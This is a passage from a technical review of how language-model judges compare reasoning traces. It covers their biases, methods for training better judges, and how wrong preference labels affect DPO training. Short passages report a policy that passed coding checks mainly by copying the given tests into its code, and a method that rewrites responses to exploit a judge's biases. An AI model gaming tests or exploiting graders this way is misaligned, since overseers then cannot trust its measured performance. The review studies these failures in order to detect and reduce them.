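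The proposed alternative splits the job into two calls. The first records each response's answer, its supporting steps and anything missing, but leaves out the citations. The second compares the records. This restored the rate of choosing the complete response to between 96.5% and 100%, but it cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, or roughly $20 per thousand comparisons with GPT-5.5. It is also unclear how much the second call contributes, because the first has already done most of the judging if it records that a step is missing.

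### The judge's own output

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Lukassen and colleagues cite 2024 research that found this preference, but they couldn't test for it because typed decision models don't write responses. They did find that three of the eight typed decision models favoured a response attributed to a famous model, while none of the 2026 language models did. Removing model names before judging is an easy way to prevent this bias.

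*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* tests more directly whether models favour their own answers. Qwen3-8B answered factual questions and then judged whether its answers were right, knowing that they were its own. It accepted 61.4% of them, while a separate copy of the same model accepted 61.7% and two larger Qwen3 models accepted 62.6% and 65.1%. Qwen3-32B was, if anything, slightly stricter with its own answers than the other judges were. Neither model showed any sign of favouritism. But every judge was a Qwen3 model, so the test couldn't detect a preference for the family's shared style. The judges also graded answers one at a time rather than comparing two.

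The cautious choice is a judge from a different model family than the policy. This rules out self-rewarding training, in which the policy grades its own traces, and the judge may be weaker or more expensive. It also won't remove mistakes that different judges share. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups.

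### Close calls and unlisted cues

All of these tests begin with a cue that someone already suspects. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new ones. A larger model rewrites the worse response to exploit known biases, reads the judge's explanations of its mistakes, and uses them to propose new biases, such as a preference for unusual information. The system then rewrites the worse responses in JudgeBench to exploit each proposed bias, and keeps the bias if the judge's error rate rises.

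Across seven small open judges, the biases it kept raised the error rate by 6.9 points on average and by 11.1 points in mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on mathematics rose from 26.6% to 42.3%. The judges initially made the fewest mistakes in mathematics, so they had more room to get worse there. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that mathematical content protects a judge from style.

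A judge's stated confidence can help catch some of these mistakes. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, cues changed 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A developer could send the uncertain pairs to a more expensive judge and keep the original verdicts on the rest. This would miss many of the verdicts that emotional tone or a citation on the better response had changed, because those cues also reversed confident choices.

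### The final answer as a cue

Unlike these surface features, the final answer is usually some evidence of quality. A judge can solve the problem itself and choose the trace whose answer matches its own. On Maya's notebook problem, a judge that gets £8 can reject a trace ending in £9 without reading any of the steps.

This shortcut works well on pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Suppose the judge solves a problem correctly with probability q. When it gets the problem wrong, it reaches the same wrong answer as the worse trace with probability m, and otherwise has to guess. Its expected accuracy is:

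q + (1 − q)(1 − m) / 2

With q = 0.9 and m = 0.2, the judge scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 / 2 = 94%. It would look excellent on a benchmark made of such pairs, even though it never checks the reasoning. On pairs where both traces give the same answer, like the two original solutions to Maya's problem, the shortcut scores 50%.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, designed a dataset to expose this shortcut. They started with sound solutions to mathematics problems and produced 1,001 flawed items that kept the original answer. In some, they deleted an essential step or shuffled the steps. In others, they removed a fact from the question, so that the solution appeared to invent it. For the rest, Gemini 3 Flash wrote academic-sounding arguments that assumed the answer.

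Graders scored each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. Each of the nine reasoning models tested could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems and caught at least 97.4% of flawed solutions that had wrong answers. But when the answer was right, the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4% of the flaws, and GPT-5 caught only 51.6%. In a separate test on easier problems, 195 people caught 74.5% of the flaws, only about 6 points below the share of problems they could solve.

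In one example, there are 60 cars and trucks in total, and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with an equation it didn't contain and dismissing the invented principle as unnecessary terminology.

### Models built for judging

One might expect reward models to do better, particularly those that grade every step. Sun and colleagues tested three process reward models and Jev, the typed decision model. The ranges below run from the worst of the four models to the best.

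| Solution | Graded correctly |
|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 79.3–89.8% |
| Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | 69.5–93.8% |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | 41.6–67.8% |
| Circular reasoning, right answer | 74–91% |
| Missing reasoning, right answer | 18–49% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught the most flaws in reasoning that reached the right answer, but it also rejected sound solutions most often. Some of its advantage may therefore come from being stricter with all solutions.

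Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons why grading each step didn't solve the problem. First, a step can be correct in itself but not follow from the earlier steps, and a model that gives too little weight to context will accept it. Second, if the training labels depend on how often a strong model can finish the solution correctly from a given step, they may miss a gap in the reasoning because the strong model fills it in.

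Some of the flaws are debatable. GPT-5.4 noticed that one solution's steps were out of order, but judged this to be poor presentation rather than faulty logic, and many teachers would probably agree. People also did little better than chance at spotting missing reasoning, which suggests that both people and models fill gaps automatically. But the instructions told the graders to penalise both missing reasoning and out-of-order steps, and included an example of out-of-order steps, so the models at least failed to apply the standard they had been given.

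There is stronger evidence that the answer itself influences the grade. The researchers took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted, and raised the final answer by one without changing the steps. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. The effect was similar when they kept the original solution and copied in only the model's internal activations for the wrong answer. Some verdicts may have changed because the new answer no longer matched the last step, but the models had accepted the same flawed steps when the answer was right.

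Zhou and colleagues argue that overlooking a fallacy is an error rather than a bias, because the judge has misjudged something relevant. That seems right for a judge that can't follow the argument. But if the task is to grade the steps, and changing only the answer changes their grade, the answer is acting much like any other misleading cue.

### From single grades to pairs

All of these results come from pointwise grading, so they are only indirect evidence about how well a model chooses between two traces. A process reward model in this experiment accepts a solution if its lowest step score is at least 0.5. If a sound trace's lowest score were 0.9 and a flawed one's were 0.7, the model would wrongly accept the flawed trace but still rank the pair correctly. One result suggests that ranking may not always avoid the error, because the flawed solutions that a process reward model wrongly accepted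 had lowest scores averaging above 0.8, similar to those of sound solutions.

Direct comparison looks more promising. Lukassen and colleagues took 500 pairs in which both responses gave the right answer, then broke the reasoning in the better one. The typical typed decision model's probability of choosing that response fell by 0.83. In Zhao and colleagues' pairs, where one response was missing a step, two of the judges always chose the complete response when the prompt was simple. A judge may overlook a missing step in a single solution but notice it when the other solution includes that step.

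But someone inserted these flaws on purpose, and the responses in each pair were often similar enough that the difference stood out. Two traces that a policy writes independently may use different methods, so a step that appears in only one isn't necessarily an omission from the other. Zhang and colleagues' correct-only pairs are closer to that situation, and two reward models that grade steps often disagreed with a stronger model's preferences on those pairs.

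*The Weakest Link* gives an example of a naturally occurring flaw in a solution with the right answer. The problem is to find the total length of four 45-inch remoras as a percentage of the length of the 300-foot whale they are attached to. The remoras total 15 feet, so the answer is 15/300, or 5%. A small model trained only on whether its final answers were right added the remoras' length to the whale's, calculated 15/315, or 4.76%, and rounded to 5%. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, compared this with a sound solution, chose the sound one and correctly explained why.

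There is limited evidence that people would agree with this judge. A human annotator checked 60 of its verdicts without knowing which training method had produced each solution, and agreed with all 60, but with so few verdicts the true rate of disagreement could still be about 5%. More importantly, those verdicts were about whether a single solution contained an error, not which of two solutions with the same answer was better. In early trials, the judge also tended to flag unusual but valid shortcuts and let small arithmetic slips pass, and either mistake could decide a close comparison.

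### Reading the steps can also mislead

Reading the reasoning doesn't always help a judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains* compares judges that see only an answer with judges that also see its trace. Qwen3-8B answered factual questions and got 23.2% of them right. Another copy of the model, acting as the judge, accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw only the answers and 88.0% when it could also read the traces. Fluent explanations led it to accept answers it had previously rejected.

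Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more sceptical instead. Its acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces, every judge, including the stronger ones, became more likely to accept the answers. The judges had to give a verdict without writing out their own reasoning, which may have made them easier to persuade.

The researchers also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the traces, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, without changing the answers. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the sentences came at the beginning, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. Judges evidently use how smoothly a trace reads as a clue to whether its answer is correct.

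### When the answer is all that matters

If users care only about getting the right answer, it is reasonable for a judge to rely mainly on the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains* makes a version of this argument. Its judges had to decide whether an answer was correct, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer, so rejecting that answer because of the reasoning would be a mistake. Reading the traces did cause some mistakes of this kind. On questions that required combining several facts, it raised the share of all DeepSeek-V3.1 verdicts that wrongly rejected a correct answer from 10.0% to 18.2%.

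The argument is convincing for judging one answer to one question. It is weaker for choosing training data, because a policy will apply what it learns to other problems. The remora method gives 5% only because of rounding. If the remoras were 60 feet long in total, it would give about 17% instead of the correct 20%. *The Weakest Link* includes a more extreme case from programming, in which the prompts contained the tests that the code had to pass. A model trained only on whether its code passed reached 92.0%, largely by copying the tests into its code. The judge found valid reasoning in 1.8% of its solutions.

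## What makes a judge better at comparing traces?

Judges tend to compare traces more accurately when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and training can make that reasoning better. Researchers have also had judges solve the problem first, check one step at a time, or compare traces instead of grading each one alone. Most of the judges in this section are small open models from 2025, so their scores are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating the best accuracy now possible.

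### Reasoning before the verdict

Developers can train a judge much as they train a model to solve mathematics problems. If they know whether a solution is right, they can automatically check the judge's verdict and reward the judge when it is correct. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *LIBRA* to build a benchmark and a family of judges.

The benchmark, Libra Bench, contains 3,740 solutions to about 200 hard mathematics problems. Five reasoning models wrote the solutions, and the researchers labelled each one correct or incorrect based on its final answer. The judge reads one finished solution at a time, without the model's intermediate thinking, and decides whether it is correct. Half of the solutions are correct, so guessing would score 50%.

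| Judge | Accuracy | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.1% | 77.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 68.5% | 69.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (thinking) | 73.7% | 90.3% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 78.8% | 90.5% | 67.3% |
| Libra-RM-32B | 80.0% | 85.6% | 74.6% |
| Libra-RM-32B-MATH | 81.7% | 88.9% | 74.7% |

Most judges that didn't think at length before judging scored between 55.1% and 69.1%, while the thinking models scored between 73.7% and 78.8%. These are different models, so thinking may not explain the whole gap. Most judges had more trouble with wrong solutions than right ones, and Libra-RM-32B-MATH beat DeepSeek-R1 only because it rejected more of the wrong ones.

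Training a Libra judge starts with rejection sampling. DeepSeek-R1 writes judgments of solutions whose correctness is known, and the researchers keep only the judgments with the right verdict. They fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose language model, on these judgments and on worked solutions to other problems. Reinforcement learning follows. The judge writes several judgments of each solution, and each judgment earns a reward:

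reward = c − max((L − L_exp) / (L_max − L_exp), 0)

Here c is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the judgment, L_exp is the expected length and L_max is the maximum length allowed. If the expected length were 8,000 tokens and the limit 16,000, a correct judgment of 10,000 tokens would get a reward of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Training then makes judgments with rewards above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

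Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning both helped. Reinforcement learning without any examples from DeepSeek-R1 reached 68.9% accuracy, and fine-tuning alone reached about 77%. Including the worked solutions in the fine-tuning data raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.1%, a small gain that suggests practice at solving problems carries over to judging.

Libra Bench tests single solutions, but Zhou and colleagues also tested their judges on pairs. The next table includes results on two sets of pairs from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), one that matches right answers with wrong ones and one that people ranked by preference.

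| Judge | PPE, right against wrong | PPE, human preference | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56.6% | 64.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.4% | 67.3% | 64.3% |
| Libra-RM-32B-MATH | 75.2% | 63.9% | 76.6% |
| Libra-RM-32B | 77.3% | 66.5% | 77.1% |

The Libra judges did much better than the others on pairs with one correct and one incorrect response, but no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on human preferences. Libra-RM-32B trained on preference pairs as well as single solutions. The MATH version trained only on single solutions and ordinary problems, yet it did almost as well on JudgeBench, so skill at grading one solution can evidently transfer to comparing two.

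However, the training labels depend on final answers. Training would reward a Libra judge for calling Maya's solution B correct, even though that solution contains two mistakes. High accuracy on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that the judge would prefer solution A.

### A controlled test of reasoning

The thinking and non-thinking models compared on Libra Bench differ in many ways besides whether they think. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports a cleaner test, with two kinds of judge trained from the same base models on the same data. RRM reasons before choosing a response, while DirectJudge chooses immediately.

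Reasoning before the verdict seems to help a judge mainly when the responses contain reasoning to check. On the reasoning section of RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter RRM, which reasons first, scored 98.3%, against 90.9% for DirectJudge. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 90.0% and 79.5%. Some of these pairs contain the formatting giveaway described earlier, but both judges could have used it. Outside that section, the larger RRM scored 81.1% on difficult chat pairs, against 85.1% for DirectJudge, and the smaller RRM did worse than DirectJudge on safety pairs. Overall, the 32-billion-parameter judges were almost level, with RRM at 91.2% and DirectJudge at 90.4%.

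The larger RRM also did well on PPE's competition mathematics pairs, choosing the right response over the wrong one in 94.3% of them, but it scored only 67.4% on graduate-level science. Taking a majority vote over five judgments raised each figure by only about one point. Voting can't help much if the judge makes the same mistake every time. Ruan and colleagues' voting test on VLRMBench produced a much larger gain, though ties may have exaggerated it.

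### Choosing what to check

A judge can write at length and still pay little attention to the fault that matters. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues call this "judgment diffusion" in *Think Twice* (2025). They used GPT-4o to sort the sentences in RRM-32B's judgments by topic and found that, on coding pairs, only about a quarter of the text dealt with whether the code worked.

Their method, branch-and-rethink, splits the judgment into two turns:

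1. The judge reads both responses, picks one to three criteria from a fixed list, such as logical reasoning or computational precision, and lists the problems it finds in each response.
2. It rereads the responses with those notes and picks a winner. For technical questions, the prompt ranks correctness above process and process above presentation.

On Maya's problem, the judge might pick computational precision in the first turn and note that B gets 6 × £1.50 wrong. In the second turn, it would check that product and look for anything else the mistake affected, such as the missing voucher.

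During reinforcement learning, a correct choice receives a reward of 0, a wrong one −10 and a badly formatted judgment −100. The large format penalty stops the judge from giving a verdict without analysis. Each turn is rewarded separately, but the reward for correctness depends only on the final choice. Jiao and colleagues tried rewarding the first turn for how much it improved the verdict, but this nearly doubled the computation and made the judge worse.

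The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 84.2% across three preference benchmarks. A version of the same judge that did everything in one turn averaged 83.3%, so splitting the work into turns added only about a point. Adding a third or fourth turn lowered accuracy, perhaps because the judge began to report faults that weren't there. RRM-32B averaged 81.7%, but that comparison is less fair because the two judges have different base models and training data.

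Those averages cover chat, safety and other general preferences. The best evidence on traces comes from the mathematics section of RM-Bench, which pairs right and wrong solutions by GPT-4o. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 94.1% on that section, the 14-billion-parameter version 92.6% and RRM-32B 91.9%. Jiao and colleagues don't report a mathematics score for the one-turn version, so it's unclear how much of the small lead came from rethinking.

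Reasoning also makes judging much slower. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge took 9.5 seconds per pair on two H100 graphics processors, while a scalar reward model with 70 billion parameters took 0.25 seconds. At those speeds, labelling 300,000 pairs one after another would take 33 days with the reasoning judge and 21 hours with the scalar model. Developers can shorten both by judging many pairs in parallel, but the reasoning judge would still use more computing time.

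### Solving the problem first

A judge that can solve a problem should find it easy to tell a right solution from a wrong one. Yet Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, found that the judges they tested chose the wrong response on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve themselves. They call this the "solve-to-judge gap" and define it as a conditional probability:

gap = P(wrong verdict | the model can solve the problem)

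In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point that must lie on y = f(x) and give the sum of its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the answer is 10. Response B does this. Response A also gets a y-coordinate of 2, but halves the original x-coordinate instead of doubling it, which gives (2, 2) and an answer of 4. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, got 10 when it solved the problem itself. As a judge, it praised A's steps, called B's point incorrect and chose A.

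When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, accuracy rose to about 95% for all the judges. Most wrong verdicts therefore seem to occur because the judge lacks the correct answer when it compares the traces, even when it could have solved the problem.

S2J trains the judge to write its own solution before it discusses the two responses. The judge earns a reward of 0.5 for a correct solution and another 0.5 for a correct verdict. For questions with no single right answer, such as creative writing, a separate scalar reward model scores the judge's answer and both responses. The judge then earns the solution reward if its answer scores closer to the better response than to the worse one. If the reward model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, S2J doesn't use its scores for that pair.

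Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs with different parts of this reward.

| Reward during training | Solve-to-judge gap | PPE, right against wrong | PPE, human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.3% | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Solution only | 44.5% | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| Verdict only | 30.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Both | 21.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Rewarding only the solution made the judge worse, presumably because it gained no reward for using that solution. Rewarding both the solution and the verdict worked best, although rewarding the verdict alone produced two-thirds of the improvement on right-against-wrong pairs. The extra three points from rewarding both are probably real but not certain, since the researchers tested at most 512 pairs from each of the five parts of that benchmark. RRM-7B scored 64.6% on the same kind of pairs, close to S2J's 65.5%,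 but trained on more than five times as many pairs.

A developer can also prompt a judge to solve the problem first, without special training. With the Libra prompt, the judge writes its own answer and then compares the response with it. Replacing a rating-only prompt with this one raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on Libra Bench from 71.8% to 78.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from wrong solutions, where accuracy rose from 56.1% to 68.0%. The two prompts also used different grading instructions, so solving first may not explain the whole improvement. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with the new prompt.

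A judge that solves the problem first may then fail to return to the traces. On VLRMBench, QVQ-72B-preview often just answered the question.

A more serious limitation is that S2J strengthens the final-answer shortcut. The reasoning tests in *S2J* pair a right answer with a wrong one, so matching the final answer is enough, but it wouldn't separate Maya's two solutions. The judge's own working could still help by showing that six notebooks cost £9 before the discount. However, Sun and colleagues reward only the final answer in that working and don't test whether the judge compares the working with the traces line by line.

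### Judging each step

Grading each step avoids some of this problem. Older process reward models score each step without explanation. Two newer methods have the judge write an analysis of the step before scoring it.

*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first redefines what counts as a step. Developers often split traces at blank lines, which can separate an equation from the sentence that introduces it. *STEPWISER* instead teaches the policy to divide its own traces into chunks that each serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the average number of steps per trace from 9.9 to 6.8 without affecting accuracy.

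To label a chunk, they have the policy finish the solution 16 times from that point and count how often it reaches the right answer. The simplest rule labels a chunk good if any attempt succeeds. But a chunk that cuts the success rate from 60% to 30% would pass this test, although it probably contains a mistake. Another rule compares the success rates after and before the chunk:

label = good if Q_after / Q_before > γ

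Q is the success rate and γ is a threshold, set at 0.7 for the larger model. If the success rate falls from 60% to 30%, the ratio is 0.5, so the chunk is labelled bad. If it falls only to 55%, the ratio is 0.92, so the chunk is labelled good. The judge then learns by reinforcement learning. It reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, writes an analysis and gives a verdict. Its reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

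On ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step, the 7-billion-parameter judge trained with this rule scored 60.5 out of 100. A version trained the same way but without written analysis scored 47.9. A version trained on unbalanced data, in which good chunks outnumbered bad ones, also scored 47.9 because it learned to call most steps correct. A third labelling rule, which also rewards progress, did slightly better, at 61.9. However, producing the labels took a lot of computation, about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors.

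She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, use human labels instead. Llama-3.3-70B writes analyses of steps from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong, and the researchers keep the analyses that agree with the human label. They fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on these, then use DPO to teach it to prefer analyses that lead to the right verdict. To score a step, the judge writes K separate analyses, and the score is the average probability of a "yes" verdict:

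R = (1/K) × [P₁(yes) + … + P_K(yes)]

With K = 10, R-PRM scored 70.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.5 for a model trained on the same human labels that gave scores without analysis. R-PRM can also detect omissions. One problem asks for the smallest two-digit prime that is not prime when its digits are reversed. The answer is 19, since 91 is 7 × 13, but the solution skips 19 and picks 23. Two older process reward models gave that step 0.99 and 0.86, while R-PRM gave it 0.05.

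### From step scores to a ranking

An answer checker can't choose among several traces that all have the right answer. Xiong and colleagues make this choice by averaging each trace's chunk scores.

However, averaging chunk scores can favour a longer trace even when its mistake is much more serious. If each good chunk scores 1 and each bad one scores 0, a trace with one bad chunk out of ten averages 0.9, while a trace with one bad chunk out of four averages 0.75. Taking the lowest score instead would give both traces 0 and leave them tied. Averaging is probably less of a problem when both traces have the right answer, since that rules out many fatal mistakes, but padding a trace with harmless chunks could still raise its score.

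Xiong and colleagues tested the ranking indirectly by fine-tuning a model on the traces it selected. The model averaged 63.0% on two sets of mathematics problems, compared with 60.9% when they selected traces only by final answer and 61.9% when a judge without written analysis ranked them. Both differences favour the judge with written analysis, but with 1,500 test problems they could partly be due to chance.

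She et al. had R-PRM pick the best of eight traces for each problem in six problem sets. Its picks were right 49.6% of the time on average, compared with 41.0% for a single attempt and 48.0% for a majority vote over the eight answers, which needs no judge. A perfect judge would have reached 61.4%. R-PRM achieved less than half of the possible improvement over a single attempt, and majority voting alone achieved most of that gain.

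Neither project reports accuracy on pairs of traces. A judge that scores better on ProcessBench may not rank traces better, since some judges on VLRMBench and MPBench were good at one task and poor at the other. Step-by-step judging also takes a lot of compute. With K = 10, judging two eight-step traces takes 160 written analyses, whereas a pairwise judge makes one judgment, or two if the developer checks both orders.

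### Comparing instead of grading

A judge may rank traces well even if it grades them poorly. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) reports that small judges performed near chance when they graded responses one at a time but gave stable verdicts when they compared pairs. Stable verdicts are useful for labelling, but a judge can consistently make the same wrong choice.

Training a judge only to pick the better response, without predicting how much better it is, may also help. Jiao and colleagues trained one version of their 14-billion-parameter judge to predict how strongly people preferred a response, on a scale from −3 to 3. It averaged 82.5% across the three benchmarks, compared with 84.2% for the version trained only to pick a winner. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the version trained on the scale, because most of the training datasets recorded only which response won, and the researchers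 had to assign an arbitrary strength to those preferences.

Ranking more than two traces requires combining pairwise verdicts. *Reward Reasoning Model* compares two ways of doing this: a knockout tournament and Elo ratings, in which beating a highly rated opponent earns more points. With eight traces per problem, a knockout takes seven comparisons and a full set of pairings takes 28. RRM-32B's final choice was right 90.0% of the time with the knockout and 90.3% with Elo, so the extra comparisons were hardly worthwhile for picking a single best trace. A developer who wants to form several training pairs from the same eight traces, however, needs the fuller ranking.

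The judge in *You Only Judge Once* reads all the responses together and scores each one in a single pass, so four responses take one pass instead of six pairwise comparisons. Unlike a pointwise judge, it can also take the other responses into account when it scores each one. Its benchmark results, given earlier, mostly concern general multimodal preferences, so they are only weak evidence that joint scoring would improve judgments of reasoning traces.

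### Training judges without human labels

Most of these methods need few or no human labels. An answer key can label solutions for Libra and pairs for S2J. For StepWiser, repeated attempts from each chunk can label the steps. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, about 180,000 of the 420,000 training pairs came from problems with known answers. GPT-4o labelled another 80,000, and any biases it has carry over into those labels.

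*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* extends the idea to vision-language models. A model writes responses of deliberately different quality, judges them, and trains on its reasoning from the judgments that match the intended order. This needs no human annotations or stronger model. But the judge can learn only the differences the model can create, and deliberate flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones. The benchmarks used to test the method also mix reasoning with other kinds of preference.

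An answer key can't rank two traces that both reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to label such pairs, so their reward model learned DeepSeek-V3.2's judgments of which traces were sound and efficient.

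## What do wrong labels do to preference optimisation?

If a judge's labelling mistakes are random and affect fewer than half the pairs, DPO still learns in the right direction on average, but more weakly. If the mistakes follow a pattern, DPO learns the pattern. Two judges with the same pair accuracy can therefore produce quite different policies.

### Random flips

Suppose trace A is better than trace B, and the judge gets the label wrong with probability ε, the flip rate. Let m be the DPO margin in favour of A. The DPO loss is −log σ(m) when the label is right and −log σ(−m) when it is wrong, so the average loss and its gradient are:

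average loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

gradient = −(1 − ε)(1 − σ(m)) + ε σ(m) = σ(m) − (1 − ε)

Training raises the margin as long as this gradient is negative. At the start, m is 0 and the gradient is −(1 − 2ε)/2, compared with −1/2 for clean labels, so flips scale the first update by 1 − 2ε. The margin stops rising at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), where σ(m) = 1 − ε. With a flip rate of 0.2, the first update is 60% of its size with clean labels, and the margin settles at log 4, or about 1.39. With a flip rate of 0.5, the gradient is zero from the start, so the policy learns nothing.

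DPO gives extra weight to incorrectly ranked pairs, including those that the judge mislabelled. As training proceeds, the mislabelled pairs gain weight relative to the correct ones. At a margin of 0.5, a mislabelled pair has a gradient weight of 0.622, against 0.378 for a correct one. At 1.39, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so with four correct pairs for every mislabelled one, the gradients cancel and the margin settles.

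Random label flips at rate ε also increase the amount of data needed. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that a corrected version of DPO (described below) needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to get the same performance guarantee as ordinary DPO with clean labels. The proof covers a simplified class of policies.

| Flip rate | Size of first update | Margin settles at | Pairs needed |
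|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | no limit | 1× |
| 0.1 | 80% | 2.20 | 1.6× |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.39 | 2.8× |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.85 | 6.3× |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.41 | 25× |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 | – |

A few percentage points of judge accuracy matter much more near 50% than near 100%. On M-JudgeBench's short traces by a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong 26.4% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%. If those errors were random, a developer would need about 4.5 times as many pairs with Gemini's labels as with perfect ones, and about 54 times as many with GPT-5's.

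This derivation assumes that the policy treats many similar pairs alike, so right and wrong labels can offset each other. A large model trained repeatedly on the same pairs might memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones.

### What happened when researchers flipped labels

In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) tested random label flips on pairs of reasoning traces. They sampled four solutions to each GSM8K maths problem and had a language model rank them. Each training pair combined the top-ranked solution with a lower-ranked one that was almost as likely under the reference policy. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels on a random share of the pairs. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on this data with DPO and with their own method, TUR-DPO.

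| Labels flipped | DPO | TUR-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 56.2% | 60.9% |
| 20% | 47.6% | 55.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 51.3% |

Abas and colleagues call these figures win rates, but they are probably the share of problems solved, because the figures for unflipped labels match the accuracies the paper reports elsewhere. The model solved 52.3% before preference training, so if that is right, DPO with 20% of the labels flipped made it worse.

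The formula doesn't predict this, since a flip rate of 0.2 should only make the improvement smaller. One possible reason is that the judge had already mislabelled some pairs. If it was wrong on 20% of all pairs, flipping a random 20% would raise the share of wrong labels to 32% (not 40%, because some flips correct a mistake). But the formula still predicts some improvement when fewer than half the labels are wrong, so memorised labels or erratic individual updates may also have contributed.

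Randomly flipping labels also hurts DPO on general instructions. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 pairs and had a reward model compare its responses with those of a model trained on clean labels. The win rate fell from 50.0% with no flips to 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

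Wrong labels can also make reward models less accurate. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a reward model on RewardBench after randomising some or all of its training labels. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomised, close to the result with clean labels, and 53.2% with all of them randomised. It fell more on reasoning and difficult chat pairs than on safety pairs, so the overall score can stay stable even when the model gets worse at the judgments that matter for reasoning traces.

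### Systematic errors

Real judges don't make mistakes at random, since cues such as length can sway them.

Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of pairs. One makes mistakes at random, and the other is wrong exactly when the worse trace is longer. The last two columns show the factor 1 − 2ε applied separately to each group of pairs. A minus sign means the update goes in the wrong direction.

| Type of pair | Share of pairs | Correct labels, random errors | Correct labels, length bias | First update, random errors | First update, length bias |
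|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar lengths | 60% | 80% | 100% | 0.6 | 1 |
| Better trace longer | 20% | 80% | 100% | 0.6 | 1 |
| Worse trace longer | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.6 | −1 |
| All pairs | 100% | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The averages in the bottom row are identical, but the policies will differ. With random errors, every group pushes the policy towards the better trace. With the length bias, the longer trace is preferred whenever the lengths differ, so the policy can fit all the labels by preferring longer traces and considering quality only when the lengths are similar. More data would help average out the random errors, but it would reinforce the length rule.

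In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared the two kinds of error on a general dialogue dataset with the small model Pythia-2.8B. They flipped some labels at random and, in a separate test, flipped labels to favour shorter responses. The table shows how often the DPO-trained policy's margin favoured the preferred response in test pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Labels flipped | Random flips | Flips favouring shorter responses |
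|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels according to length did more harm than flipping 40% at random. The length results don't get steadily worse as more labels are flipped, so the differences between individual rows may be noise, but the gap between the columns is consistent. So the flip rate alone is a poor guide to how much damage a judge's labels will do.

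### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues correct for random flips by changing the loss. Let L(w, l) be the usual DPO loss for a pair labelled with w as the chosen trace and l as the rejected one, and let L(l, w) be the loss with the labels swapped. Robust DPO uses:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss that clean labels would have given. To see why, write L₊ for the loss with the correct label and L₋ for the loss with the wrong one. The judge gives the correct label with probability 1 − ε and the wrong one with probability ε, so the average of the numerator is:

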